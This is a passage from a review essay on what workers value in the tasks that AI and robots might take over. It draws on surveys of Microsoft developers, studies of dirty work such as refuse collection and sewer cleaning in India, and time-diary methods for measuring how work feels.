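A close match means somebody has patented something that sounds like the task. The product may not exist, or may not work well enough for anyone to buy it. The patent data also end in 2022, before chatbots became common at work, so the measure could miss much of what language models now do.

The researchers asked workers 33 questions about how each task feels, including the five pointlessness statements and questions about freedom, status, relationships and happiness. They had human answers for only 171 tasks, so they had GPT-4o answer as if it held each job, which extended the ratings to 10,131 tasks in 512 occupations. The main results therefore reflect GPT-4o's estimates of how workers feel. The researchers compared 3,179 computer-based tasks with high exposure to 2,349 with low exposure.

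The researchers reported a difference only if it was statistically significant, after correcting for the number of questions, and reached at least 0.1 points on the five-point scale. Seven of the 33 dimensions met both conditions:

| Dimension | High-exposure tasks compared with low-exposure tasks |
|---|---|
| Needs novel ideas or creativity | +0.29 |
| Makes the worker feel happy or positive | +0.13 |
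| Gives freedom in how to do it | +0.11 |
| Makes the worker feel socially supported | −0.11 |
| Builds relationships | −0.15 |
| Needs emotional awareness | −0.21 |
| Benefits from in-person interaction | −0.23 |

These differences are small. The gap in happiness is the same as if one in eight high-exposure tasks scored a full point higher than the low-exposure tasks and the rest scored the same. For four of the seven dimensions (happiness, freedom, social support and relationships), the confidence interval extends below the researchers' threshold of 0.1, so the true difference may be smaller than that. They defend the low threshold by arguing that differences are often much larger within particular sectors, such as the arts.

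The seven include none of the five pointlessness statements, nor the question about whether a task feels meaningful or worthwhile. The study found some evidence that AI is slightly more likely to reach enjoyable tasks, but no comparable gap in how meaningful the tasks are.

The researchers repeated the comparison using only the human ratings of the 171 tasks, and report that the results held up for every dimension except creativity, which had shown the largest positive difference of the seven. They suggest that the workers "tended to underestimate the novelty of tasks", while the model drew finer distinctions. That is an odd defence in a study of how workers experience their work, because the model was supposed to reproduce the workers' own ratings.

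The check on the other six is also weaker than it sounds. It compares averages and highlights the dimensions that were significant in the model's ratings, so it supports the direction of the differences more than their size. The researchers also chose the surveyed tasks partly for their high exposure, which leaves less contrast to measure. The finding that AI is less likely to reach social and emotional work is the more believable half of the result, because the differences are larger and the human ratings show the same direction.

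High exposure doesn't mean anyone will lose the task, either. The 2023 patent study predicts that AI will augment the work of neurologists and software engineers, among others, without replacing them. An art director who gets layouts from an AI system might try out more ideas, or spend the day tidying up its drafts. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* warns of the second outcome, which it calls "mass demoralization", but the researchers did not follow anyone through the change.

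This study and the pointlessness study share two authors and draw on the same 202 workers and 171 tasks, so they are not independent evidence. When Ghia and colleagues write that their results are in line with the earlier paper, they are partly comparing results from the same survey.

Comparing the two papers shows how mild a "high" pointlessness score can be. Ghia and colleagues place preparing and reviewing legal documents at the pointless end of their scale. On the other paper's scale from 0 to 4, lawyers rated the task's pointlessness 1.93 on average, which is almost exactly neutral. GPT-4o, answering as a lawyer, rated it 0.

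### What software developers at Microsoft wanted to keep

Surveys that cover many occupations can ask only a few people about each task. In *AI Where It Matters*, Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues (2025) studied one occupation in more depth by emailing a survey to 8,000 software developers at Microsoft in July 2025. They received 1,193 responses and kept 860 after removing incomplete or careless responses and those from people who had never used AI tools.

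The survey covered 20 tasks, from coding to mentoring, in five categories. Respondents chose the two or three categories closest to their own work and rated each task on four qualities:

- **Value:** how important the task is.
- **Identity:** how far it reflects their interests, expertise and sense of themselves as professionals.
- **Accountability:** how responsible they feel for the outcome.
- **Demand:** how much mental effort it takes.

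They also rated how open they were to AI support and how often they already used AI for the task. They then answered two open questions, and *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) uses the answers to work out which systems developers want built. According to that paper, the second question asked what they did "not want AI to handle" and why. The Stanford survey did not ask workers why they would keep a task.

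The table shows how much openness and use changed when a rating rose by one standard deviation, with both outcomes also in standard deviations.

| Quality of the task | Openness to AI support | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| Identity | −0.09 | +0.15 |
| Accountability | +0.07 | +0.18 |
| Demand | +0.12 | +0.09 |

People can want help with work that matters to them and also want to be rid of work that doesn't, so the first row need not contradict Ghia and colleagues' finding that people want to hand over work that feels pointless. Those researchers asked workers how much of a task they wanted a machine to do for them, whereas the Microsoft survey was about support.

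Identity was the only one of the four that made developers less open to AI, though they used AI more for the tasks they identified with. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that developers use it to extend their craft while protecting their ownership of the work. Another possible reason is that the best AI tools in 2025 were for coding, the task developers identified with most. Either way, usage records would have given the wrong idea of which tasks developers wanted to protect.

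The next table gives the percentage of developers who agreed that a task had each quality.

| Task | Value | Identity | Accountability | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 98.0 | 97.0 | 94.9 | 77.1 |
| System design | 97.9 | 91.3 | 87.6 | 90.7 |
| Testing | 96.9 | 59.0 | 84.4 | 86.8 |
| Documentation | 85.4 | 31.4 | 68.8 | 79.3 |
| Communicating with clients and other stakeholders | 80.5 | 35.0 | 61.9 | 67.8 |
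| Mentoring and onboarding | 68.8 | 70.0 | 62.2 | 67.1 |

Developers would probably rate documentation low on a pointlessness scale, since 85 percent considered it valuable. But only 31 percent identified with it, and it was among the chores developers most wanted AI to take over, along with setting up software environments and monitoring systems. Even within coding, they wanted help with the routine parts. One developer wanted AI to produce standard code and test cases, "which I know how to write, but I don't want to write".

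In their written answers, developers gave several reasons for holding on to a task. Some enjoyed the work. One did not want AI to write code because "that's the part I enjoy and is the core of my work". Others cited their responsibility, like the developer who would not fully delegate the final review of code because "my approval puts my name on it". Some feared losing their skills or missing the chance to learn by doing. Many did not trust the tools, which they said made things up and did not understand the wider system. Distrust was a large part of the reason developers kept AI away from system design, so those answers may have changed as the tools improved.

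Only 35 percent of developers identified with talking to clients, so the regression would suggest automating it, but they wanted to keep it because it depends on trust and empathy. They resisted automating mentoring even more, for similar reasons. The four ratings don't measure how a task affects a relationship, so a survey that copied them without the open questions would miss this.

About 15 percent of the developers replied, and all of them work for a company that sells AI coding tools, as do several of the researchers. The four qualities and experience with AI tools together account for only a quarter of the variation in openness. Experience had a larger association with openness (0.19) than any of the four qualities did.

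### Help, authority and overload

A follow-up paper, *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), analyses written answers from 448 Microsoft developers about how much authority they would give an AI system. The numbers of responses and exclusions exactly match those of the earlier survey, so the 448 are apparently the members of its 860 respondents who wrote something substantial.

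The researchers used three language models, deciding by majority vote, to sort 1,535 answers about particular tasks into five levels of AI autonomy. At level 1 the AI has no role, and at level 2 it only makes suggestions. At level 3 it produces the work, but a developer must approve it. At level 4 it goes ahead unless a developer steps in, and at level 5 it acts alone. Two researchers recoded the answers of 67 participants and agreed closely with the models. The survey never asked developers to choose a level, so the levels are inferences from short comments.

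In 74 percent of the answers, developers accepted level 3 at most. The typical limit was level 3 for coding, testing and operations, and level 2 for design and for work such as mentoring and communication. Different qualities mattered at different points on the scale:

- Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI produce the work at all. Each standard deviation of accountability cut the odds of going from level 2 to level 3 by 18 percent.
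- Those who identified with a task were less likely to give up the final say. Each standard deviation of identity cut the odds of going from level 3 to level 4 by 22 percent.
- Those who found a task demanding were more likely to give up the final say, with odds 20 percent higher per standard deviation.

The first result helps explain why accountability made people more open to support in the earlier paper. A developer who will take the blame for a mistake may want a machine to check the work but still refuse to let it do the work.

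Workers who want a task automated may be responding to a heavy workload rather than choosing freely. One developer who loves coding would still let AI do it alone because "there is simply too much work to do". An employer who increased workloads could make staff more willing to give up tasks they value, then cite the survey as evidence that they wanted to.

The measured qualities, traits and task categories together explain only 7 percent of the variation in the level of automation developers accepted. The figure rises to 49 percent once the model allows for consistent differences between individuals. Two developers who rate the same task similarly often accept different levels of automation, and the only way to find out what each accepts is to ask them.

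### How other developer studies compare

Software developers outside Microsoft also want to stay in control. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99 more between August and October 2025. All 26 respondents who mentioned repetitive tasks considered AI agents suitable for them, and all 20 who mentioned documentation considered agents suitable for that. More respondents considered agents unsuitable for high-level planning (23) than suitable (13), and nobody thought agents could replace human decisions. Many of these answers concern what agents could do in 2025, so they may already be out of date.

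These developers also enjoyed the change. On average, they rated how much they liked working with agents, compared with working without them, at 5.1 out of 6. One with 20 years of experience wrote that there was "no way I'll EVER go back to coding by hand". The researchers deliberately sought out enthusiasts by recruiting survey respondents from AI-related GitHub projects, so the score is weak evidence of how most programmers feel. But it shows that experienced people may be glad to give up writing code, the task that Microsoft's developers identified with most.

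In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026) followed 22 developers at the software company SAP for four days. The developers were generally satisfied with AI, particularly for monotonous, repetitive and structured tasks. This agrees with the Microsoft answers about chores, although being satisfied with a tool for a task is weaker evidence for automating it than wanting to be rid of the task.

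By contrast, *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (September 2026) describes software practitioners who felt that AI had taken over the activities that defined them professionally. One complained that it was "taking away all the fun parts", and some wondered what their expertise was worth if all they had to do was write prompts. Engineers, testers and architects felt this most. Some Microsoft developers had feared these losses a year earlier, but individual accounts cannot show how common they are.

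Programmers who are enthusiastic about agents and those who are disappointed by them may have liked different things about programming. Someone who enjoys seeing a finished product gets one sooner with an agent, while someone who enjoys solving the problem by hand loses the part of the work they like most. A survey that asks only whether people identify with "coding" would put both in the same group.

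### Questions to add to a task survey

An employer who is already asking staff to rate their tasks can learn much more from a few additional questions about each one:

1. *What would go wrong if nobody did this?* If the answer is "nothing", and the people who receive the work agree, it may be better to drop the task than to automate it.
2. *Do you have the time and information to do it properly?* If not, fix that first and ask again.
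3. *Which part would you miss?* A developer might miss working out a solution but not typing it in, which would suggest automating only the second part.
4. *Who answers for mistakes?* If the worker will still be responsible, they need time to check the machine's output and the right to reject it.
5. *Who else would notice if a machine did it?* This brings out relationships with clients, patients or junior colleagues that a rating of importance can miss.
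6. *Would you still want to hand it over if you had half as much of it?* Someone who answers no may need another colleague more than a machine.

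## Checking the label "dull, dirty and dangerous" against workers' experience

For physical work, which the Stanford survey left out, people who build robots usually follow the "three Ds", a rule of thumb that robots should take dull, dirty and dangerous work because nobody wants to do it. This is a claim about workers' preferences, but the people who repeat it have seldom asked any workers. An outsider can look up how often a job injures people, but whether it is dull or dirty depends much more on who is judging. A job that deserves all three labels can still include tasks that workers would be sorry to lose.

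### What roboticists mean by the three words

In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*, Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues (2026) examined how researchers use the phrase in 919 peer-reviewed robotics papers published between 1980 and 2024. Only 25 of the papers (2.7 percent) define any of the three words, and only 80 (8.7 percent) name a job as an example, most often pilot, soldier or farmer. About a fifth of the papers cite a source for the phrase, but only 15 of those sources contain a definition.

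The method probably missed some definitions. Software extracted only the sentences containing the phrase and the three sentences on either side of each, so a definition elsewhere in a paper would not count. One researcher annotated the extracts. But even if five times as many papers defined the phrase as the method found, about six in seven would still not define it.

Most of the definitions they did find come from writing about drones and military missions. In that context, "dull" means a flight too long for a pilot to stay focused, "dirty" means an area contaminated by chemical, biological or nuclear material, and "dangerous" means a mission that faces enemy air defences. Few people would insist on sending a pilot on such missions. But people don't look down on a pilot for flying through contaminated air, whereas many look down on someone who empties bins or bedpans. A roboticist who applies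 the phrase to care homes changes the meaning of "dirty", probably without noticing.

Riek and Irani (2025), in *The Future Is Rosie?*, trace the idea of "dull, dirty and dangerous" work to Japan's "three Ks", *kitanai*, *kitsui* and *kiken* (dirty, demanding and dangerous). The Japanese label referred to jobs that mostly went to migrants and lower-class workers, so from the start it was partly about who did the work.

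The public doesn't seem to share the rule either. For *Should Robots or People Do These Jobs?*, Ju and Takayama surveyed 134 robotics experts and 258 other people between 2008 and 2010. Each respondent rated 28 of 812 O*NET jobs on a seven-point scale from people to robots, first on which would be more capable, then on which they would be more comfortable with if both were equally capable. The average ratings were close to the middle of the scale.

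The researchers then searched 277 job characteristics from O*NET for ones that predicted the comfort ratings. Their best model explained 3 percent of the variation between jobs in the non-experts' ratings and 10 percent in the experts'. With so many characteristics to choose from, some of those selected were probably included by chance. But if dirt or danger strongly shaped opinion, it should have shown up in the models. The closest characteristic that did was cramped workspaces, and the experts preferred people to do that work.

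Most of the people who gave these ratings had never done the jobs. The ratings may matter to a firm that serves the public, but they don't show what the workers want.

### What sociologists mean by dirty work

The American sociologist Everett Hughes applied the phrase "dirty work" to tasks as well as whole jobs. He observed that nearly every occupation has some dirty work, and that people rising in status pass theirs down, as doctors hand tasks to nurses and nurses hand them to aides. A nurse who wants a machine to empty bedpans may therefore dislike the task's low status as much as its unpleasantness.

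Hughes's 1962 essay *Good People and Dirty Work* draws on conversations in Germany after the war about the Nazis' mass killings. He asked how millions of ordinary people had lived alongside the killings. He answered that the killers had acted partly as agents for the rest of the population, who disliked the victims and preferred not to know the details. He saw something similar in American prisons, where guards do things to inmates that the public would rather not hear about but may not really oppose. The journalist Eyal Press, writing in The Salt Lake Tribune (2021), applied the argument to Americans who carry out lethal military strikes. He thinks everyone is implicated in such work, even though the people who do it are "conveniently hidden from us".

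Hughes's argument points to a problem with giving dirty work to machines. If software makes a debt collector's threatening calls, the collector no longer has to make them, but the debtor still receives them, and the people who benefit from the work have even less reason to think about how it is done.

Later researchers made the idea more precise. Ashforth and Kreiner, in *Contextualizing Dirty Work*, describe three sources of stigma, and one job can have several:

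- **Physical taint** comes from contact with garbage, death, bodily waste or danger, as in the work of janitors and morticians.
- **Social taint** comes from serving others or from dealing with stigmatized people, as chauffeurs and prison officers do.
- **Moral taint** attaches to work that others consider sinful, deceptive or intrusive, such as exotic dancing and debt collection.

The same substance can carry stigma in one job and not in another. Ashforth and Kreiner retell a sociologist's observation that a hospital's morgue attendant always took off his bloodstained gown before entering the staff cafeteria, while surgeons often kept theirs on. They suggest that the blood on the attendant's gown reminded people of death, and the blood on the surgeons' gowns reminded them of saving lives. Nursing is respected in many countries, but in Bangladesh many people regard nurses as immoral because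 they work night shifts and have physical contact with strangers.

The stigma of a job also depends on who does it. People with low status tend to end up in stigmatized jobs, which then confirm their low status in others' eyes. One waste picker in Mumbai complained that people praised citizens who volunteered to clean the streets but gave him no credit for doing the same work every day.

Machines can change the stigma of dirty work without ending it. Ashforth and Kreiner argue that garbage trucks and mining equipment shield workers from some of the dirt, and so some of the stigma. But as fewer people do physically dirty work, they stand out more from everyone else. If a hospital automates most of its cleaning, the few remaining cleaners may get the worst tasks and less respect. Ashforth and Kreiner concede that much of their account is speculative, because few studies compare stigma across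 times and cultures.

### How workers defend the worth of the job

Researchers often find that people in stigmatized jobs don't think badly of themselves, despite the stigma. To explain this, Ashforth and Kreiner (1999), in *How can you do it?*, argued that shared stigma helps create a strong workplace culture, which gives workers ways to defend the value of what they do. They named three ways of changing what the work means (reframing, recalibrating and refocusing) and two ways of handling other people's opinions.

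| Defence | What workers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reframing | Give the work a positive meaning, or deny the negative one | Debt collectors present themselves as helping customers |
| Recalibrating | Change the standard they judge by, so that the good parts count for more | Aged-care workers stress the difference they make near the end of someone's life |
| Refocusing | Concentrate on the parts that carry no stigma | Doctors treating people with HIV concentrate on the intellectual challenge |
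| Selective comparison | Compare themselves with people who seem worse off | Garbage collectors think of the unemployed, or of workers stuck on machines all day |
| Discounting outsiders | Give little weight to critics who don't know the job | Workers put an insult down to the speaker's prejudice |

These defences help predict which machines workers will resent. Workers who take pride in the result, such as a clean street, can keep that pride when a machine does more of the lifting, but those who cope by focusing on the better parts of the job will lose a great deal if the machine takes those parts and leaves the stigmatized ones.

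Ethnographers have found both pride and resentment among workers in such jobs. The anthropologist Robin Nagle studied New York City's sanitation workers for her 2013 book *Picking Up*. According to Nakajima and colleagues, she describes an "invisibility syndrome" in which the workers know that the city depends on them but feel that the people they serve don't see them. The sociologist Clare Stacey interviewed home care aides for a 2005 article, *Finding Dignity in Dirty Work*. The aides complained of overwork and strain, but many, especially those who had left service jobs they found alienating, drew dignity from caring for people.

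Home care also shows why it is hard to separate the dirty task from the rest of the job. Washing a client is physically tainted work, but it is also when the aide and the client talk. Ashforth and Kreiner note that employers already tend to break care down into physical chores, so a domestic worker may have to "steal" time from the chores to comfort someone lonely. A washing robot could free up time for that comfort, or the employer could use it as a reason to shorten the visit.

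Some expressions of pride need checking, because managers encourage them. In *Normalizing dirty work*, Ashforth, Kreiner and colleagues interviewed managers in 18 stigmatized occupations, who described countering the stigma, for instance by promoting positive beliefs about the work. The debt collection example in the table comes from a manager quoted in HR Salon's *Somebody Has to Do It*, who insisted that collectors are there "to help the customers, not to hassle them". A manager who has to fill vacancies has their own reasons to say this, and staff who repeat it to an interviewer may be quoting their training.

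### Pride does not cancel harm

Some people do stigmatized work because they have no alternative. For *Intersectionality in Intractable Dirty Work*, researchers interviewed 46 ragpickers and garbage removers in Mumbai, along with people who bought from them or worked for charities that help them. The waste workers lived in or around slums, came from the lowest caste and worked 14 to 16 hours a day, often without safety equipment. One covered his mouth and nose with an old handkerchief, the only protection he could afford.

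Many workers said they had no way out, because the work taught no skills that other employers wanted and left them no savings. Yet they also valued it because it paid daily, fed their families, and might give their children a better life. One man had left a furniture business for ragpicking because the business paid him late. When asked why they did the work, one ragpicker answered, "If we call it dirty, then what will we eat?" The researchers conclude that seeing both the bad and the good in the work helped people carry on.

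The interviewers did not ask the ragpickers about machines, so we can't infer from this pride or the danger whether they want to keep handling garbage or would welcome a machine that did it. The interviews do show that losing the task without another income would be a disaster for them.

Moving into stigmatized work from another job can also damage a person. Ashforth and Kreiner quote a former corporate manager from Zimbabwe who became a care worker in Britain: "I'm destroying the person I know." Other workers may come to accept a low position as fair. *Identity dynamics in occupational dirty work* explores this possibility by adding system justification theory, the idea that people defend arrangements that disadvantage them, to the original account. People may also stop wanting what they can't have, which complicates every survey of preferences.

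Official figures can understate harm too. Nakajima and colleagues cite estimates that administrative databases miss up to 70 percent of occupational injuries. Workers may not report an injury because they fear their supervisor's reaction, cannot afford time off, or do not realise that the job caused it. Many systems count an injury only if it leads to time off, so they are most likely to miss injuries to people who can least afford to stay at home.

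Injury rates are also unstable in small occupations. A few deaths among elephant trainers in one year would make theirs look like the deadliest job in the country, though in most years none of them dies. Safety limits based on studies of men in factories and construction may not protect women, whose jobs more often involve repetitive strain or long hours of standing.

Being proud of a job doesn't make people hostile to machines either. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) surveyed more than 9,000 workers in several countries and found them generally more positive than negative about the effect of automation and new technologies on their safety and comfort. They were also positive about the effect on their autonomy, pay, promotion and job security, though Americans were the most pessimistic. Views on pay and job security were most positive in countries with strong social safety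 nets, such as France and Germany, where losing a task is less frightening. A survey of workers tends to miss people who have lost their jobs to machines, so the true balance is probably less favourable.

### Refuse collection and the side-loading truck

Nakajima and colleagues tested their definitions on refuse collection, which most people would expect to deserve all three labels. They define dangerous work as work that results in injury or a risk of harm, dirty work by its taint, and dull work as work that is repetitive and lacks autonomy. The American data they gathered mostly support the labels:

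| Question | Refuse and recycling collectors in the United States |
|---|---|
| How often does the job injure people or make them ill? | 3.6 times the national rate, and 1.4 times the rate in other transport and material-moving jobs |
| How do outsiders rank it? | 34.2 on a prestige scale from 0 to 100, between embalmers (25.4) and personal care aides (46.5) |
| How repetitive is it? | 57 percent say they continually make repetitive motions |
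| How much control do workers have? | 39 percent say they are free to decide their tasks, priorities or goals |

Conditions are often worse elsewhere. By one estimate, more than three quarters of waste workers in the Global South work informally, usually without basic social protection. In a study of waste pickers in Bogotá and Durban, 80 percent reported repeated harassment by the public.

Workers' own accounts are more mixed than these figures. Collectors describe their routes and schedules as repetitive, and some suffer from low self-esteem, but they also like talking to people on the route and working with their crew. Nagle found that New York crews had their own "house rules" that got round management's formal ones, a large private vocabulary, and long-standing funds to help colleagues in trouble. That may be why Nakajima and colleagues list autonomy among the things collectors value,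 although most of those surveyed nationally said they had little of it.

Collectors also value variety. In one shift they may inspect and drive the truck, coordinate with the crew, lift bins, spot badly sorted waste and unload. Some of this evidence is old and comes from an unusual workplace. Nakajima and colleagues cite a new edition of a 1978 study of San Francisco collectors who owned their company. Workers with less say over their day may enjoy the variety less.

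The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommends automated side-loading trucks to prevent back injuries and muscle strains. The driver moves a joystick in the cab, and a hydraulic arm picks up and empties the bin. The institute also recommends sensors that warn of people near the truck and help prevent collisions.

The new truck takes away the most harmful task, but also several things that collectors like about the job. One person can now do the round, so the crew and some of the jobs disappear. The driver stays in the cab, driving and operating the arm, and has less chance to talk to residents. Garbage collectors who consoled themselves that they weren't stuck on a machine all day would now be stuck on one. Cameras and sensors can also leave workers feeling watched, as GPS tracking did in New York. The Robotics and AI Institute, where the reviewers work, describes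 the result as a sole worker with a joystick, surrounded by surveillance.

Nakajima and colleagues inferred these losses from how the truck operates, and did not measure satisfaction before and after a city introduced it. Drivers with damaged backs might be delighted with it. The truck also keeps people out of traffic, where vehicles hit and kill collectors, and camaraderie is not worth that risk. The question is whether a city could get most of the safety with smaller losses. For example, a lift at the back of an ordinary truck, which raises bins that a collector has wheeled over, would remove most of the lifting and keep the crew, but the crew would still be working in the road.

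### "No one wants those jobs anyway"

Riek and Irani count the belief that nobody wants these jobs among five myths that make automation look harmless. They accept that robots suit highly toxic and dangerous work, such as cleaning up hazardous waste or clearing mines. But they argue that many jobs are dirty or dull mainly because of how employers and society treat the people who do them. With proper equipment, time, pay and respect, caring for an old person can be safe and rewarding. A dull job might become more interesting if workers set the pace, did it together or alternated it with other tasks. But workers who could lose their jobs or be deported have little chance to push for such changes.

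Nakajima and colleagues give an example of how outsiders misjudge dullness. Some women in India walk for miles to gather firewood, which looks like drudgery. The anthropologist Meena Khandelwal found that for some of them the walk is an essential time to socialise and support one another. Replacing wood stoves would protect their lungs but also end the walks.

Riek and Irani describe their paper as a "motivated literature review", and they collect evidence for one side. They rely on research showing that workers in stigmatized jobs see themselves positively, but someone can be proud of being a gravedigger and still want a machine to do the digging. Their best evidence is about particular tasks. A nursing home in Japan tried a robot called Hug, which lifts patients and could have saved staff from serious back injuries, but within days it was in a closet. The residents found it uncomfortable,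 and the care workers felt that it took away the most important part of their job, caring with their own hands.

Welfare, Hallowell and colleagues interviewed 50 assembly-line workers at an American factory where almost all the work was manual for *Consider the Human Work Experience when Integrating Robotics in the Workplace*. They disliked health and safety problems, repetition and feeling rushed. They liked social interaction, movement and exercise, autonomy, problem solving, variety and building things with their hands.

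The answers support two of the three Ds, danger and dullness. Workers also complained of feeling rushed, which the label leaves out and a robot that never tires can make worse. Automating the fetching of parts could also make the job worse, because the walk gives workers exercise and a chance to talk, two of the things they liked most. An engineer who sees only the time spent walking would miss this. The interviews took place at a single plant and averaged under nine minutes, so they can't show how common these views are, but an employer could run similar ones in a week.

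### Where workers demand the machine: sewer cleaning in India

The case for a machine is much stronger when the work is deadly and the workers' own organisations ask for change. In India, men still climb into sewers and septic tanks to clear them by hand, and toxic gases regularly kill them. Almost all of these workers are Dalits, members of castes once called untouchable, and caste has pushed families into the work for generations.

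Safai Karmachari Andolan, a movement of people from these communities, has campaigned for decades to end the practice. A 2013 law banned employers from sending people into sewers and septic tanks without protective equipment. In 2014, in a case the movement brought, India's Supreme Court ordered the state to pay one million rupees to the family of each person who died in a sewer since 1993. The court tripled the sum in 2023 because the deaths had continued.

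Sewer cleaning has few of the attractions of refuse collection in New York. A sewer cleaner has no secure municipal career to protect, and the stigma of the work follows his children. But the movement demands both machines and other work for the people who do the cleaning now, because a contractor who buys a machine could hire someone else to run it. The government's NAMASTE scheme, which promotes mechanised cleaning, therefore offers sanitation workers subsidies to buy the equipment themselves.

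Sewer cleaning therefore differs from refuse collection in ways a developer can check. The task kills people, the workers' own representatives want it to end, and nobody has described a part of it that workers would miss, though they would still need the income.

### The work that automation hides

A robot that takes over a dirty job often creates another, less visible one. Riek and Irani describe research at an automated recycling plant, where workers constantly supervise the sorting machines, repair them and anticipate problems. Parts wear out, and wet bags on rainy days cause the AI to make errors. The researchers who studied the plant call this work "patchwork", because workers have to keep patching the system. Clearing a jam may put someone closer to both the garbage and the moving parts than sorting did.

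The hidden workers are often far away. Nakajima and colleagues point to technicians who remotely steer driverless cars that get into difficulty, and to people who label data or remove disturbing material from websites. Companies seldom mention these workers to customers. This repeats the pattern Hughes described, since the public gets a clean service and doesn't have to think about who deals with the mess.

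Some of this work is visible but easy to ignore, such as that of the supermarket employee who hurries between self-checkout machines to enter override codes, clean the glass and reposition items for the scanner. Riek and Irani argue that when such systems fail, staff often do more work than the old process required. They offer no figures for how often that happens, and a reliable system may save far more work than it creates. A developer can compare a particular system with the process it replaced by listing the new tasks, counting the hours they take, and asking the people who do them to rate them in the same way as the old ones.

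### The review's checklist as a procedure

Nakajima and colleagues turned their definitions into a one-page worksheet. They advise developers to start with existing data, because people rarely use such tools when they demand a lot of effort. Applied to one task at a time, it works roughly like this:

1. **Name the task, the job and the industry.** "Lifting bins on a household round" is specific enough to investigate, whereas "waste management" is not.
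2. **Check the danger.** Look up injuries and hazardous exposures, including harassment, over several years and in more than one source. The International Labour Organization and the US Department of Labor both publish figures. Then ask who would have been afraid to report an injury, or unable to.
3. **Check the dirt.** Record any physical, social or moral taint. Prestige surveys show how outsiders rank the job, which is not the same as how workers feel about it.
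4. **Check the dullness.** Find out how repetitive the task is and how much control workers have over it. A repetitive task that people do at their own pace, or in company, may not be dull.
5. **Ask how workers see each of these.** Collect both good and bad experiences, from interviews, diaries, observation or published ethnographies.
6. **Look at the setting.** Note who does the work, in what country and on what kind of contract. The same task can be a steady career in one city and a last resort in another.
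7. **Look for bias in the sources.** Find out who collected each figure or story and why, and which workers are missing from it.
8. **Compare the results with a particular machine.** List what it would remove, as in the case of the side-loading truck, and what new work it would create.

The worksheet has no question about whether workers want the machine. A developer who has reached step 8 can show workers the list of what they would gain and lose and ask whether they would accept the exchange.

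## Measuring preferences through time diaries and wage trade-offs

When asked about automation, workers who fear for their jobs may not judge a task on its merits. Researchers can also learn what people value in their work without mentioning machines. They can ask how people felt during each part of a day, or offer them pairs of jobs with different pay and conditions and see which they choose. Psychologists and economists designed these methods to study daily life and whole jobs, so an employer has to adapt them before using them on a single task.

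### How work feels while people do it

Kahneman et al. (2004), in *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience*, introduced the *day reconstruction method*, in which people rebuild the previous day from memory. They surveyed 1,018 employed women and analysed the 909 who had worked on the day they described. Each woman divided the day into episodes, gave each one a short name, and noted when it began and ended. For each episode, she recorded what she was doing, where, and with whom, and rated 12 feelings from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much). The average day had 14 episodes of about an hour each, and the questionnaire took 45 to 75 minutes.

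Respondents complete the diary first because it helps them recall the actual day, whereas general questions tend to draw out people's beliefs about themselves. In earlier surveys that asked how much people enjoyed each kind of activity, time with their children ranked first and working at their job ranked fourth. In the reconstructed days, both ranked near the bottom. Kahneman et al. explain the gap as the difference between "I enjoy my kids" and "but they were a pain last night". The Stanford survey asked a general question about enjoying a task, so its answers may overstate how much workers enjoy the task during the working day.

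| Activity | Positive feelings | Negative feelings | Competent | Impatient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socializing | 4.59 | 0.57 | 4.32 | 1.20 |
| Eating | 4.34 | 0.59 | 4.12 | 0.95 |
| Housework | 3.73 | 0.77 | 4.23 | 2.11 |
| Working | 3.62 | 0.97 | 4.45 | 2.70 |
| Commuting | 3.45 | 0.89 | 4.09 | 2.60 |

Of the 16 activities, only commuting brought less positive feeling than working, and none brought more negative feeling or impatience. Yet only two activities made the women feel more competent than work did.

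Working conditions made a large difference. Women who were under constant pressure to work quickly rated their enjoyment of work at 2.88, against 3.96 for those who were not. The difference is about the same as that between commuting and shopping with a partner.

People may misremember how they felt even a day earlier. *Are You Happy While You Work?* (Bryson and MacKerron, 2013) avoids this problem by using data from Mappiness, a British phone app that signals users at random moments. Users rate how happy, relaxed and awake they feel, and record where they are, whom they are with, and which of 40 activities they are doing. The researchers analysed 1.3 million responses from 20,946 people in paid work, about 63 each. This let them compare how each person felt while working and at other times, so that a generally gloomy temperament wasn't mistaken for an effect of the work.

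On a scale from 0 to 100, people were about 8 points less happy when working than when not. After adjusting for whatever else they were doing at the time, the gap was 5.4 points, and only being sick in bed scored worse (20.4 points lower). Compared with being at home, alone and not working, people were 2.9 points less happy when working alone at home and 6.5 points less happy when working alone at their workplace. People who chatted or socialized while working were about as happy as when they weren't working.

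The app's users were young and well off, with a median household income about twice the national figure. The app's single button for "Working, studying" is a more serious limitation for planning automation, and the women's diaries also treated work as one activity. Neither study can therefore show whether a nurse feels worse recording vital signs than interpreting tests.

An employer can adapt a time diary by replacing its list of activities with a list of tasks. Kahneman et al. also suggest a shorter version, which asks people to recall the last time they did a particular activity. A hospital could ask, "Think of the last time you updated a patient's chart. How long did it take, who was with you, and how did you feel?" Nurses can answer in a few minutes, and the question doesn't have to mention software.

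### Why feelings and meaning can disagree

Paid work makes people less happy in the moment but more satisfied with their lives, and losing it causes a steep fall in wellbeing. Bryson and MacKerron considered whether stress explained the low mood at work. When they adjusted for how relaxed people felt, the gap in happiness shrank from about 8 points to 0.8. This probably overstates the role of stress, because people who dislike what they are doing also feel less relaxed. In a summary for the LSE Business Review blog, the researchers conclude that people would rather be doing other things than working, and need money to persuade them.

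People also consider different things when they judge their work as a whole than when they report how they feel during it. In the diary study, excellent benefits had a correlation of 0.18 with job satisfaction but only 0.10 with mood at work, because few people think about their pension while on the job. The risk of a layoff also made little difference to how much the women enjoyed their work, so a diary is a poor guide to whether workers would keep a task for the sake of security.

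A task can also feel bad and still be worth doing. A nurse might be tense throughout a conversation with a dying patient's family and later regard it as the best thing they did that week. A hospital that automated the tasks with the lowest happiness scores might start with that conversation. Asking workers to rate how worthwhile each episode felt, as well as how happy they were, would help prevent this. A task that scores low on both ratings is a reasonable candidate for a machine.

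### Why market wages are hard to read

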